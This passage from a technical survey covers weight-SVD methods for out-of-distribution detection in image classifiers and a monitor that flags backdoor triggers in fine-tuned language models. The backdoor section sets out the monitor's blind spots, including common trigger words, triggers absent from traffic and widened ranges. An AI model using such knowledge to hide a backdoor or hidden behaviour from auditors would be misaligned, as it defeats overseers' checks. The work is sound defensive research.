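Another experiment kept the two scores but changed the source of the directions. The PCA version treats the 512 directions of highest variance in the training features as decisive and the remaining 1,536 as insignificant. The null-space version treats only the null space as insignificant. The table gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both on far-OOD data.

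| Source of directions | Cosine score, insignificant part | Shaping and energy, decisive part | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 63.00 / 71.55 | 18.75 / 96.10 | 17.30 / 96.17 |
| PCA, one direction moved | 34.94 / 90.62 | 17.54 / 96.36 | 15.43 / 96.73 |
| Null space of the head | 31.11 / 92.20 | 17.80 / 96.35 | 15.10 / 96.78 |
| SVD of the head (ActSub) | 29.51 / 92.74 | 29.31 / 93.58 | 14.29 / 96.96 |

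With the cosine score, directions from the weights beat the PCA residual by 21 points of AUROC. Moving a single direction into the residual, the one that raises all logits equally, closed 90% of that gap. PCA had placed this direction among the decisive ones because features vary a lot along it. Since the direction is calculated from the head's weights, the improved PCA version uses both the weights and the features.

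Zöngür and colleagues conclude that it is important to distinguish how much features vary in a direction from how much that direction affects the classifier's output. The result supports this, but it doesn't show that the moved direction is special, because the null space doesn't contain that direction and still had an AUROC of 92.20%.

Both cases might have a simpler explanation. Unlike a PCA residual, the null space can include high-variance directions, and perhaps a few of these are enough for the cosine score to work. One could test this by moving into the PCA residual a different high-variance direction that does affect the softmax output. If the AUROC rose as much, variance would explain the improvement, rather than irrelevance to the classifier.

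The source of the directions matters much less once the scores are combined. On far-OOD data, the full detector had an AUROC of 96.96% with SVD directions and 96.73% with the improved PCA, while SCALE alone had 96.53%. This gain over SCALE is small given the need to store training features, but the FPR95 improved more clearly, from 16.53% with SCALE to 14.29%.

The shaping results also test the interference argument. Removing only the null space before shaping left the far-OOD AUROC almost unchanged, at 96.35%, while also removing the head's weakest directions lowered it to 93.58%. On near-OOD data, also removing those directions raised the AUROC from 81.68% to 84.90%. The weak directions seem to interfere with shaping when outliers resemble familiar images but help when they don't.

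The split of feature space can also come entirely from data. *WDiscOOD* (2023) uses discriminant analysis, which looks for directions that separate the classes well compared with the variation inside each class. It finds both discriminative and residual directions this way, without an SVD of the head.

### A separate split for each class

ActSub uses the same directions for every image. CORE, the detector of Yang and colleagues, chooses a direction according to the class that the network predicts, and it doesn't need an SVD. If $w$ is the head's row of weights for the predicted class, CORE splits the feature vector into a part along $w$ and a remainder:

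$$h_{\parallel} = \frac{w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\, w, \qquad h_{\perp} = h - h_{\parallel}$$

For each class, CORE averages the remainders of some training images and scales the result to length one. It then measures the cosine similarity between a test image's remainder and the average direction for its predicted class. The idea is that real members of a class share features that the classifier doesn't need in order to recognise them, while the remainder of an outlier given the same label points in a different direction.

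CORE rescales this similarity and the energy score, each by its own mean and standard deviation on familiar data, and adds them to get the final score. The ImageNet tests used only about 13 training images per class, and performance was stable when Yang and colleagues used more.

CORE had an average AUROC of 84.9% across five combinations of network and familiar data, including two transformers. Energy averaged 80.6%, and MDS++, which measures distances to class means after scaling features to length one, averaged 83.6%. CORE came first in three of the five cases. Its average lead over MDS++ is small, but many of the other detectors did very badly on at least one network. On ViT-B/16, for example, a nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 44.8%, worse than guessing.

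CORE's remainder does not affect the predicted class's logit, but it generally affects the other logits and the energy score. Yang and colleagues describe it as everything that the classifier discards, which is accurate only for the predicted class's logit. In a ResNet-50 head, the remainder has 2,047 dimensions, of which up to 999 can affect other classes' logits. It is therefore quite different from the null space, which affects no logits.

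The two parts of the vector are perpendicular, but they can still vary together from image to image, so the two scores aren't necessarily independent. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 between the scores and call the failures approximately independent. With correlations of that size, each score can catch outliers that the other misses, but the two will also share some failures.

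### Weight directions in many layers

ActSub and CORE use only the features that enter the head. A research group centred on the University of Bologna applies weight directions to earlier layers as well. Manovi, Capelli and colleagues (2024), in *SVD-based Peephole and Clustering to Enhance Trustworthiness in DNN Classifiers*, compressed a convolutional network's internal features with an SVD and then clustered them. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, developed this into a detector called MACS, which prepares each chosen layer as follows:

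1. Attach the layer's constants to its weight matrix as an extra column, compute the SVD, and keep the leading right singular vectors.
2. Project the layer's input for each training image onto those vectors, and standardise every coordinate to have mean zero and variance one.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussian clusters to the results without using class labels.
4. Record what share of each cluster's training images belongs to each class.

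In each layer, a new image gets a probability of belonging to each cluster, and these give a probability for each class. Suppose dogs make up 80% of one cluster and 10% of another, and an image belongs to the first with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. That layer gives "dog" a probability of 0.73.

MACS combines the probabilities from all layers into a map with one row per class and one column per layer. It builds a typical map for each class from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently. The final score is the cosine similarity between an image's map and the typical map of its predicted class. An image that the network labels as a dog will score low if most layers give higher probabilities to other classes.

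Capelli and colleagues justify using the leading singular vectors with the Eckart–Young theorem. For random inputs that vary equally in every direction, these vectors preserve the layer's output better than any other set of the same size. Real activations don't vary this way, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The standardisation in step 2 removes differences in scale, so the singular values affect only which directions MACS keeps.

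Like softmax probabilities, MACS memberships add up to one, even for an activation far from every cluster. A single layer therefore can't show that an image belongs to no cluster, so MACS has to detect outliers through unusual patterns across layers.

Typicality maps, a 2026 method for vision transformers, also use the leading right singular vectors of every layer, but they fit a density for each class along those directions. Unlike cluster memberships, densities can be low for every class at once, so they can show directly that an activation is unlike all the familiar classes, provided later steps don't rescale the values to add up to one.

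Both methods compare images with training data along the leading directions, where ActSub's cosine comparison worked worst on far-OOD data. The findings don't strictly conflict, because ActSub's test covered only the head of a ResNet-50, and the class labels may have shaped an earlier layer's leading directions less strongly. But the head result is a reason to also test the inner layers' directions with smaller singular values.

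### Whether the earlier layers add anything

Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on 25 layers of a ViT-B/16 that they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. With Places as the outliers, MACS had an AUROC of 88%, compared with 84% for softmax confidence. With house numbers as the outliers, both had 90%. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, the two detectors were within one point of each other on both outlier sets.

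They report that MACS and an image-filtering method called Feature Squeezing did best among the detectors that don't train on outliers. One exception in their table is a simple detector that measures distances to class averages, using only the features that enter the head. With the same transformer, it had an AUROC of 97% on Places and 90% on house numbers. With VGG16, it did much worse, at 69% and 45%.

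*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) had earlier reported a similar result on the same type of transformer. The paper is mainly about text, but it also includes experiments on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR images. The last layer always detected outliers very well, and combining layers did not improve on using it alone.

Other papers give more support for using earlier layers. *Prototype Fusion* combines features from successive convolutional blocks in a training-free detector, and reports that intermediate layers are as informative as the final features. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) finds that using the path an image takes through the layers improves OOD detection, though the gain depends on the network and the type of outlier.

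The clearest benefit of MACS was in detecting adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to a familiar image that make the network mislabel it. Two of the attacks that Capelli and colleagues tried cause confident mistakes, so on ViT-B/16 softmax confidence detected them only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 55% and 56%, compared with 87% and 85% for MACS. MACS nearly doubled the computing time per image on the transformer and almost quadrupled it on VGG16.

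## Detecting unusual inputs from the change fine-tuning makes to the weights

MACS and the other detectors described so far decompose whole weight matrices, which mix together everything a network has learned. Many public language models are fine-tuned, meaning that a developer trained an existing base model further. The base model is often public too, so one can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones to isolate the change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) decomposes only this change and flags inputs that activate its leading directions to an unusual degree.

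Their main targets are backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. A user who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered inputs to learn from. To show why this matters, Zhong and Raghunathan ran PCA on the activations of a backdoored model. PCA separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but failed when it contained only ten.

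### Why subtract the base weights

For an activation vector $a$ entering a layer, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i, \qquad \Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

where the singular values and vectors are those of $\Delta W$. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, interpret $v_i$ as an input pattern and $u_i$ as what the fine-tuned layer additionally writes when that pattern is present.

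Suppose fine-tuning teaches the small example layer, with singular values 3 and 1, to respond to the third feature, which it used to ignore:

$$W_{\text{tuned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The difference has a single component, which maps the third feature to the second output. Decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly gives singular values of 3 and 1.12, and the smaller component mixes the new response with the old one.

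Zhong and Raghunathan tested on five backdoored models whether subtraction is necessary. Without it, their monitor caught every triggered input on two models, just under half on two others and 7% on the last, with false-alarm rates of about 10%. With subtraction, it caught at least 99% on all five, with false-alarm rates below 1%. They suspect noise left over from the models' random initialisation obscures the signal in the raw weights.

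Subtraction doesn't remove every influence of the base model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranked all the tokens (words or word fragments) in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on them. The rankings for two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar studied different matrices than Zhong and Raghunathan did, but the result is a reason to suspect that some leading directions reflect the base model more than the new training.

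### How the monitor works

A transformer language model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention and feed-forward parts to this vector. The monitor decomposes the changes to the two matrices that write those outputs, which are the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down matrix:

1. For each layer, subtract the base version of both matrices from the fine-tuned version and compute the SVD of each difference.
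2. Keep the 20 left singular vectors with the largest singular values from each difference, which makes 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. After each layer, compute the cosine similarity between every token's residual vector and each of that layer's directions.
4. Record the lowest and highest cosine for each direction as its normal range.
5. Flag a new input if any token falls more than 0.01 outside any range, then widen the range to include it.

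If the cosines for one direction ranged from −0.10 to 0.15 on ordinary conversations, the method would not flag a token at 0.155 but would flag one at 0.30. The full version keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's tokens, and skips the last three layers for numerical stability.

The monitor uses left singular vectors because they lie in the space of the residual stream. But the cosine is computed with the whole residual vector, not just the part that $\Delta W$ added. Earlier layers and the base weights can also contribute along the same direction, so a flag doesn't prove that $\Delta W$ caused the unusual value.

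A simple argument limits the false alarms. After $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the next one has a chance of $1/n$ of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions,

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2t}{n}$$

In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the monitor follows 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%, or 10% counting the separate ranges for user and model tokens. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because one odd conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once. Keeping more directions would loosen the bound, which applies only to inputs that resemble the calibration traffic.

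After a triggered input widens a range in step 5, a similar one may go undetected, so the detection rates below apply to a trigger's first appearance.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B. Some were trained with LoRA, which freezes the base weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Others were trained with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also tested three models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a topic.

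For the backdoored models, the normal traffic was 50,000 conversations. Nine tenths of them were used to set the ranges and the rest to measure false alarms. For the unlearned models, the normal traffic excluded the forgotten topic. The table shows the share of target inputs that the monitor flagged before the model replied and by the end of its reply.

| Model | Before reply | After reply | False alarms |
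|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four backdoors | 97–100% | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, several alternative triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two kinds of backdoor | 100% | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, alternative triggers | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning, five backdoors | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.79% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 34% | 36% | 0.74% |
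| Unlearned harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.90% |

The paper describes the backdoor results as 93% to 100% across nine setups, but the LoRA model with alternative triggers reached only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan say this is because two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration conversations. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, the share flagged before the reply rose from 27% to 53%, but the share flagged by the end rose only from 67% to 70%. Common trigger words therefore seem to explain only part of the failure.

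The detection rates for full fine-tuning are averages over 45 saved models, but these are five snapshots from each of nine training runs, so they provide fewer than 45 independent tests. The rates also depend on the quality of the fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the experiment, a small and inconsistent dataset produced models that wrote incoherent text, and average detection after the reply ranged from 56% to 99%.

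Measuring directions separately helps. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the monitor with a simpler test that measures only how far the fine-tuned model's activations are from the base model's. With a false-alarm rate of about 2% on ordinary chats, the simpler test caught 97% of triggered prompts on one model and 12% on another. It also flagged between 39% and 85% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. The overall distance between activations combines the effects of safety training and the backdoor, which the monitor can distinguish because it measures directions separately.

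A direction can be useful for detection without being the largest in its matrix. In one backdoored model, the twelfth largest direction cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest.

The model that had unlearned biology and hacking recovered much of its knowledge when flagged directions were removed from its activations. This suggests that those directions help produce the learned behaviour and aren't merely correlated with it. The same intervention mostly failed on the Harry Potter model.

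### What a flag means

Zhong and Raghunathan use "anomalous" to mean a part of the fine-tuning data that gives the model unexpected behaviour, not inputs outside the training distribution. A flagged input may closely resemble fine-tuning examples, and it is unusual only compared with everyday traffic. A text unlike anything in the model's training data can go unflagged if it produces normal values along the monitored directions. The monitor's detection rates therefore can't be compared with the OOD results for image classifiers.

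A flag also doesn't mean that the model will misbehave. In the full fine-tuning runs, the backdoors became established at around step 250, but in six of the nine runs the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. It seems to have detected that the model was learning to recognise the trigger before the hidden behaviour was fully in place.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found a related problem when they translated the leading directions into words. They trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored models, but with only normal answers. For a LoRA backdoor that switches off refusals, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Comparing a model with its base can therefore show that it was fine-tuned without showing whether it has a backdoor.

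The monitor checks inputs, so it can detect only behaviour that occurs in the traffic it receives. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a whole adapter without running the model. It feeds statistics of the adapter's singular values to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored adapters. This kind of test can alert a user before deployment, but it can't identify the dangerous inputs.

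### Findings in released models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to study the fine-tuned chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest cosines for each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words.

About 5% of Llama's summaries mentioned mathematics or formulas, compared with 2% of Qwen's and 1.5% of OLMo's. Only Qwen had directions related to politics, including Chinese political essays. All three models had a few directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Zhong and Raghunathan confirmed that OLMo's public fine-tuning data contains such material.

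Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while Llama had two and OLMo one. On 50 requests where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This confirms the finding about Qwen, but the number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour, because OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama despite having fewer emoji directions.

Missing directions are also hard to interpret. Political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data but produced no political direction. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that fine-tuning can include data that doesn't change the model's behaviour much. Many of the summaries were vague. Between 47% and 67% contained the word "multilingual", and some described only where the text broke off.

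None of this rules out a backdoor in the three models. If no conversation contained the trigger, the audit had nothing to find.

### When the change is long or spread out

The method requires both the base and fine-tuned weights, and the base must be the model's true parent. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that a released fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B doesn't descend from the main released version of its base model. The cosine similarity between their weights was 0.00, compared with at least 0.99 for ordinary base and chat versions of the same model. The difference between the mismatched weights still had a spectrum like that of a real fine-tune, so a user should compare the weights themselves before decomposing their difference.

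The new behaviour must also show up among the 20 leading directions of at least one matrix. LoRA makes this likely because it limits the rank of the change in advance. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a public collection of LoRA backdoors, and Petrowitsch and colleagues give a rank of 8 for its recipe. If those models followed the recipe, at most eight of the 20 directions per matrix contain any of the change.

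Full fine-tuning does not limit the rank of the weight change. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) examined models trained further on code. Even at the earliest checkpoint, the weight changes had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, and the rank grew with more training data. According to the paper, adding weak random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spectrum.

Altaf shows that such a change can still have a few strong directions. In a fully fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the largest component accounted for 4.2% of the sum of squared singular values on average, compared with 0.6% for random noise. But about 54% of the components were needed to reach 90% of the sum. Altaf found the same pattern, a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones, in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters. The monitor would cover the strong directions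 but little of the tail.

A strong direction isn't necessarily meaningful. When Altaf trained the same model on text with its words in random order, the largest component's share rose to 9.0%, the highest of all the datasets.

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* takes a more extreme approach, keeping only the largest component of each weight change and then questioning the resulting model about its behaviour. On 56 test models with hidden behaviours, an AI investigator identified the behaviour 85% to 98% of the time for one type of training, but only 18% to 38% for another. The weight changes in the second group were less concentrated, but those models had also been much less likely to disclose their behaviour before any training to hide it, so concentration may not be the whole explanation.

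The method found nothing in a separate model that had learned 52 biases, but keeping two or three components revealed three of the biases. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which presents the same method, concludes that fine-tuning concentrates behavioural changes in a few directions. However, all 56 test models used LoRA, which restricts weight updates to low rank, so the training method itself caused some of that concentration.

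The monitor can tolerate more spread because it keeps 20 directions per matrix. Its results on the five reinforcement-learning models are encouraging. Zhong and Raghunathan compared those models with the original Llama 2, before any chat training, so the weight difference included safety training as well as the backdoor, and the monitor still caught 99.8% of triggered inputs. Their own full fine-tunes were much narrower, with three passes over 1,252 examples. A harder test would keep a rare behaviour fixed, add increasing amounts of ordinary fine-tuning data, and record when the behaviour's direction drops out of the top 20.

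## Why training might store familiar data in a few weight directions

Every detector described so far relies on training having left a usable pattern in the weights. The case for such a pattern has four parts:

1. The spectrum is concentrated, so a few singular components make up most of a weight matrix.
2. The large components encode the structure of the familiar data.
3. Unfamiliar features line up with these components differently from familiar ones.
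4. A single layer is enough to see the difference.

These claims are separate because a matrix could be low-rank for reasons unrelated to the data, and unfamiliar inputs could use the same directions as familiar ones. RankWeight relies on unfamiliar features aligning more strongly than familiar ones with the largest component, while null-space detectors rely on unfamiliar features falling outside the main directions.

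### What weight decay does to the classification head

For the classification head, a short calculation settles part of the question. Let $a$ be the feature vector entering the head, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $y$ the correct answer, written as a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights (weight decay):

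$$J(W) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{c} y_c \log p_c\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|_F^2$$

The average is over the training examples. The gradient of the first term is $-\mathbb{E}[(y-p)a^\top]$ and that of the second is $\lambda W$. At a stationary point the two cancel, so

$$W = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,a^\top\big]$$

Each row of $W$ is therefore a weighted sum of training feature vectors. An image of class $c$ adds its features to row $c$ in proportion to $1-p_c$, and an image of any other class subtracts its features in proportion to $p_c$. The row space of $W$ lies within the span of the training features, so if no training feature vector has a component along some direction, the head maps that direction to zero.

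The equation also limits the rank of $W$ to $C-1$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The entries of $y$ and of $p$ each add up to one, so the entries of $y-p$ add up to zero, and so do the rows of $W$. This accounts for the direction in ActSub that raises all logits equally and has a singular value close to zero.

That near-zero value doesn't even require training to reach a stationary point. In ordinary gradient descent, the data never change the sum of the rows, because every example contributes zero to it. Only weight decay acts on the sum, shrinking it at each step, so what remains is a trace of the random starting weights. (Optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, so the cancellation is not exact there.)

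A head with two classes and three features shows both results. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0, 0) for the first class and (0, 1, 0) for the second, equally common, and $\lambda$ is 0.0455. The solution is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & -1.1 & 0 \\ -1.1 & 1.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and each training input gets a probability of 90% for its true class. The only non-zero singular value is 2.2, along the direction (1, −1, 0). The head ignores the third feature, which never appeared in training. But it also ignores the direction (1, 1, 0), even though both training inputs have a component along it.

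### What the equation leaves open

A direction gets a large singular value if features along it correlate with the remaining prediction errors, $y-p$. Common features needn't correlate with these errors, so the singular values don't rank directions by familiarity. In the example, the training inputs have equally large components along (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), yet the singular values are 2.2 and 0.

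The equation also contains no unfamiliar data, so it can't show that unfamiliar features lie outside the row space. For example, the unfamiliar input (0.71, −0.71, 0) has length one, like the training inputs, and lies entirely in the row space. Its ratio $R$ is 1 and its energy score is 1.60, compared with 0.71 and 1.20 for each training input, so it would count as more familiar than the training data on both scores.

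For a large dataset, even the result about the span says little. ImageNet has far more training images than ResNet-50 has features, so the training features almost certainly span the whole space. A weaker version survives. For any direction $v$ of length one, the equation implies

$$\|Wv\| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\,|a^\top v|$$

so the head cannot amplify a direction strongly if training features barely use it. With a common choice of $\lambda = 0.0001$, however, the bound allows a gain of 14,000 times the average component.

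Finally, real training may not reach such a point, because it stops after a fixed number of steps, each computed on a random batch of images. Anyone with the training data and the value of $\lambda$ could test a downloaded head by comparing the two sides of the equation.

### Low rank without much learning

The same stationary condition applies to every weight in a network, and *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) uses it to study deeper layers. Under the paper's conditions, a network made only of linear layers ends up with weight matrices of rank one, and some nonlinear networks have low rank on average. The paper measures this with the stable rank:

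$$\operatorname{sr}(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 when a single component makes up the whole matrix, and it grows as the singular values become more even. For the earlier example layer with singular values 3 and 1, it is 1.11.

In the paper's experiments, stronger weight decay made the weight spectrum more concentrated even in networks that misclassified many images. A concentrated spectrum can therefore reflect weight decay more than what the network has learned about its data.

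*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) describes a theorem showing that when a deep linear network learns a low-rank target, all its weight updates stay within one small subspace throughout training. A trained matrix could still have full rank if its random starting weights were large, because the theorem covers only the updates. This focus on updates fits the practice of subtracting a base model's weights before decomposing a fine-tuned model.

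*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that early in training, under certain conditions, most layers of a sufficiently deep nonlinear network have activations that are close to rank one. The weights need not be close to rank one. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, point to earlier work on transformers that found low-rank features but not low-rank weights. A survey in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the known links between weight decay and low rank as holding in idealized settings.

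### A fully trained head has no largest component

Training can continue long after a classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this phase on three types of network and seven datasets. They found that the features of each training image move towards the average for its class. Measured from the overall average, the class averages become equally long and equally far apart, forming a simplex, and each row of the head comes to point in the same direction as its class's average. The researchers called this pattern neural collapse.

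For a completely collapsed head with $C$ classes,

$$WW^\top = \alpha^2\Big(I - \frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This matrix has the eigenvalue $\alpha^2$ repeated $C-1$ times and the eigenvalue zero once. The head therefore has $C-1$ singular values, all equal to $\alpha$, and no largest component to remove. With three classes and two features, for example, the rows could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and both singular values would be 1.22.

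When singular values are equal, the SVD's choice of perpendicular directions in the row space is arbitrary. RankWeight avoids this problem by editing the layer before the head, but ClaFR decomposes the head itself. A collapsed head for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have 999 directions with equal singular values, which is too many to call "a few". ClaFR's usual setting would keep 900 of them, and which 900 would depend on rounding errors.

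Neural collapse better supports detectors that measure the whole null space. Under neural collapse, familiar features would lie entirely in the row space once their overall average is subtracted. Unfamiliar features might lie there too, since Papyan and colleagues describe the collapse for training images.

Real heads may be far from this ideal. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists requirements for collapse, including training past zero error and having at most one more class than there are features. ViT-B/16 has too few features to meet the second requirement on ImageNet. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that collapse is gradual and begins before training error reaches zero. Unequal singular values in a real head may therefore show how far it is from full collapse, and in which directions.

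Researchers disagree about whether collapse helps detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) induces it by inserting two layers with frozen simplex weights before the head. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training penalty that pulls features towards their class averages makes detection worse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse makes detectors miss outliers with simple structure. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes an especially severe loss of rank in networks trained on images from a single domain. These results are compatible if collapse makes familiar features cluster more tightly but also squeezes unfamiliar features into the same space.

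### The Marchenko–Pastur edge

Even a random matrix has large and small singular values, so a claim about concentration needs a baseline. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Song and colleagues applied to feature maps, provides one for weights. If a large random matrix has $m$ rows, $n \ge m$ columns and entries with standard deviation $s$, nearly all its singular values lie in the range

$$s(\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{m}) \;\le\; \sigma \;\le\; s(\sqrt{n}+\sqrt{m})$$

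The upper limit is the Marchenko–Pastur edge. For a 1,000 by 2,048 matrix with $s = 0.02$, the range is 0.27 to 1.54. A singular value of 3 would therefore be strong evidence that training had created structure, but a value of 1.5 would not, even though it is more than five times the lower limit.

Weights usually start out random, so departures from this range show where training has changed them. Staats and colleagues looked for such departures in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B. They also compared each matrix's right singular vectors with the main directions of variation in the activations entering it.

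In one of BERT's feed-forward up matrices, singular vectors from both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5 with an activation direction. A random vector in that 768-dimensional space would have a best overlap of around 0.1. Singular vectors whose singular values fell within the random range had much lower overlaps. This supports the idea that large components encode the structure of ordinary data, but in this matrix some of the smallest components did too.

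The edge is a one-sided test, because learned structure can also lie below it. If training adds a single rank-1 pattern to a random matrix, a singular value rises above the edge only if the pattern's own singular value exceeds $s(mn)^{1/4}$. In the 1,000-by-2,048 example, a pattern with a singular value below 0.76 produces no visible outlier.

Estimating the noise level $s$ from trained weights can also produce false outliers. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to the attention matrices of 11 transformers and estimated $s$ from the median squared singular value. With the standard formula for the edge, this estimate is too low for square matrices, so about 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix would count as outliers, making up 72% of the sum of squares. The paper reports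 34% and 79% for the value matrices of Llama 2 7B, which are square, so these counts are weak evidence of learned structure.

Deleting components gives more direct evidence. When Dewage and colleagues removed every component above the edge from Mistral 7B's attention matrices, accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 81.4% to 25.6%, close to guessing. But those components made up 44% to 88% of the sum of squares, depending on the type of matrix, so a large drop is unsurprising.

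Removing components from below the edge lowered accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions on which guessing gets 25%. In Llama 2 7B, removing as many components as there were above the edge lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 32.9%. In Llama 3 8B, removing about a fifth of the value components, all from below the edge, lowered it from 66.0% to 25.4%. Dewage and colleagues conclude that these components are not purely noise. They also note that trained networks often have heavy-tailed spectra, which don't divide neatly into a random bulk and a few outliers.

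Even a truly random component can matter, because later layers learn to use it. Staats and colleagues trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. They removed components amounting to 80% of the sum of singular values in those two layers. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to about 50% in the normal network, but from 46% to the level of random guessing in the network with frozen layers.

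### When small singular values matter in transformers

SeTAR deletes small components from feed-forward up matrices, but Staats and colleagues found useful information in the smallest components of such matrices. They divided the singular values of Pythia's matrices into tenths and deleted one tenth at a time. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the up and down matrices, deleting the smallest tenth hurt the model's text predictions more than deleting some of the middle tenths. The smallest components of these matrices began to align with the activations only late in pretraining.

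Staats and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Deleting the smallest tenth of the components before fine-tuning didn't clearly change the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards sharply reduced it. They suggest this explains why Sharma and colleagues could improve models by removing small components, while a study that compressed fine-tuned models found those components essential.

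The order of the steps could account for part of the difference, since fine-tuning after a cut can repair the damage. If the explanation is right, SeTAR's cuts should be safer on a general model such as CLIP than on a model fine-tuned for one task. But Staats and colleagues tested accuracy and text prediction on language models, so their results don't show which components an image detector needs.

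### Whether unfamiliar features leave the familiar directions

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier explanation of why unfamiliar features might miss the main weight directions in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They observed that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards a constant. This constant is usually close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class.

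Kang and colleagues propose that training features and weights occupy overlapping low-dimensional subspaces. Unfamiliar features overlap less with the weights, so they shrink from layer to layer until the constants added by the network dominate the output. The researchers tested this on small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the images or added noise, the share of each feature vector's squared length along the leading right singular vectors of the weights fell, and the outputs of the later layers shrank.

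These experiments support the third part of the case, but they used distorted images of known classes, such as a rotated 6. A clear photograph of an unknown class may give different results. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial images.

Kang and colleagues' theorem covers a simplified two-class network. When the network is sufficiently deep and wide, each layer approaches rank one. The final output for an unfamiliar input is then small if, in some layer, the input's features have only a small component along that layer's dominant direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar inputs meet this condition, reasoning that training never optimizes the network for them.

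*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) proves that an input is OOD if its features lie even partly outside the smallest subspace that contains the features of familiar data. The proof assumes that features vary continuously with the input. The features of all sufficiently similar inputs then also lie partly outside the subspace, so familiar data never occur near that input.

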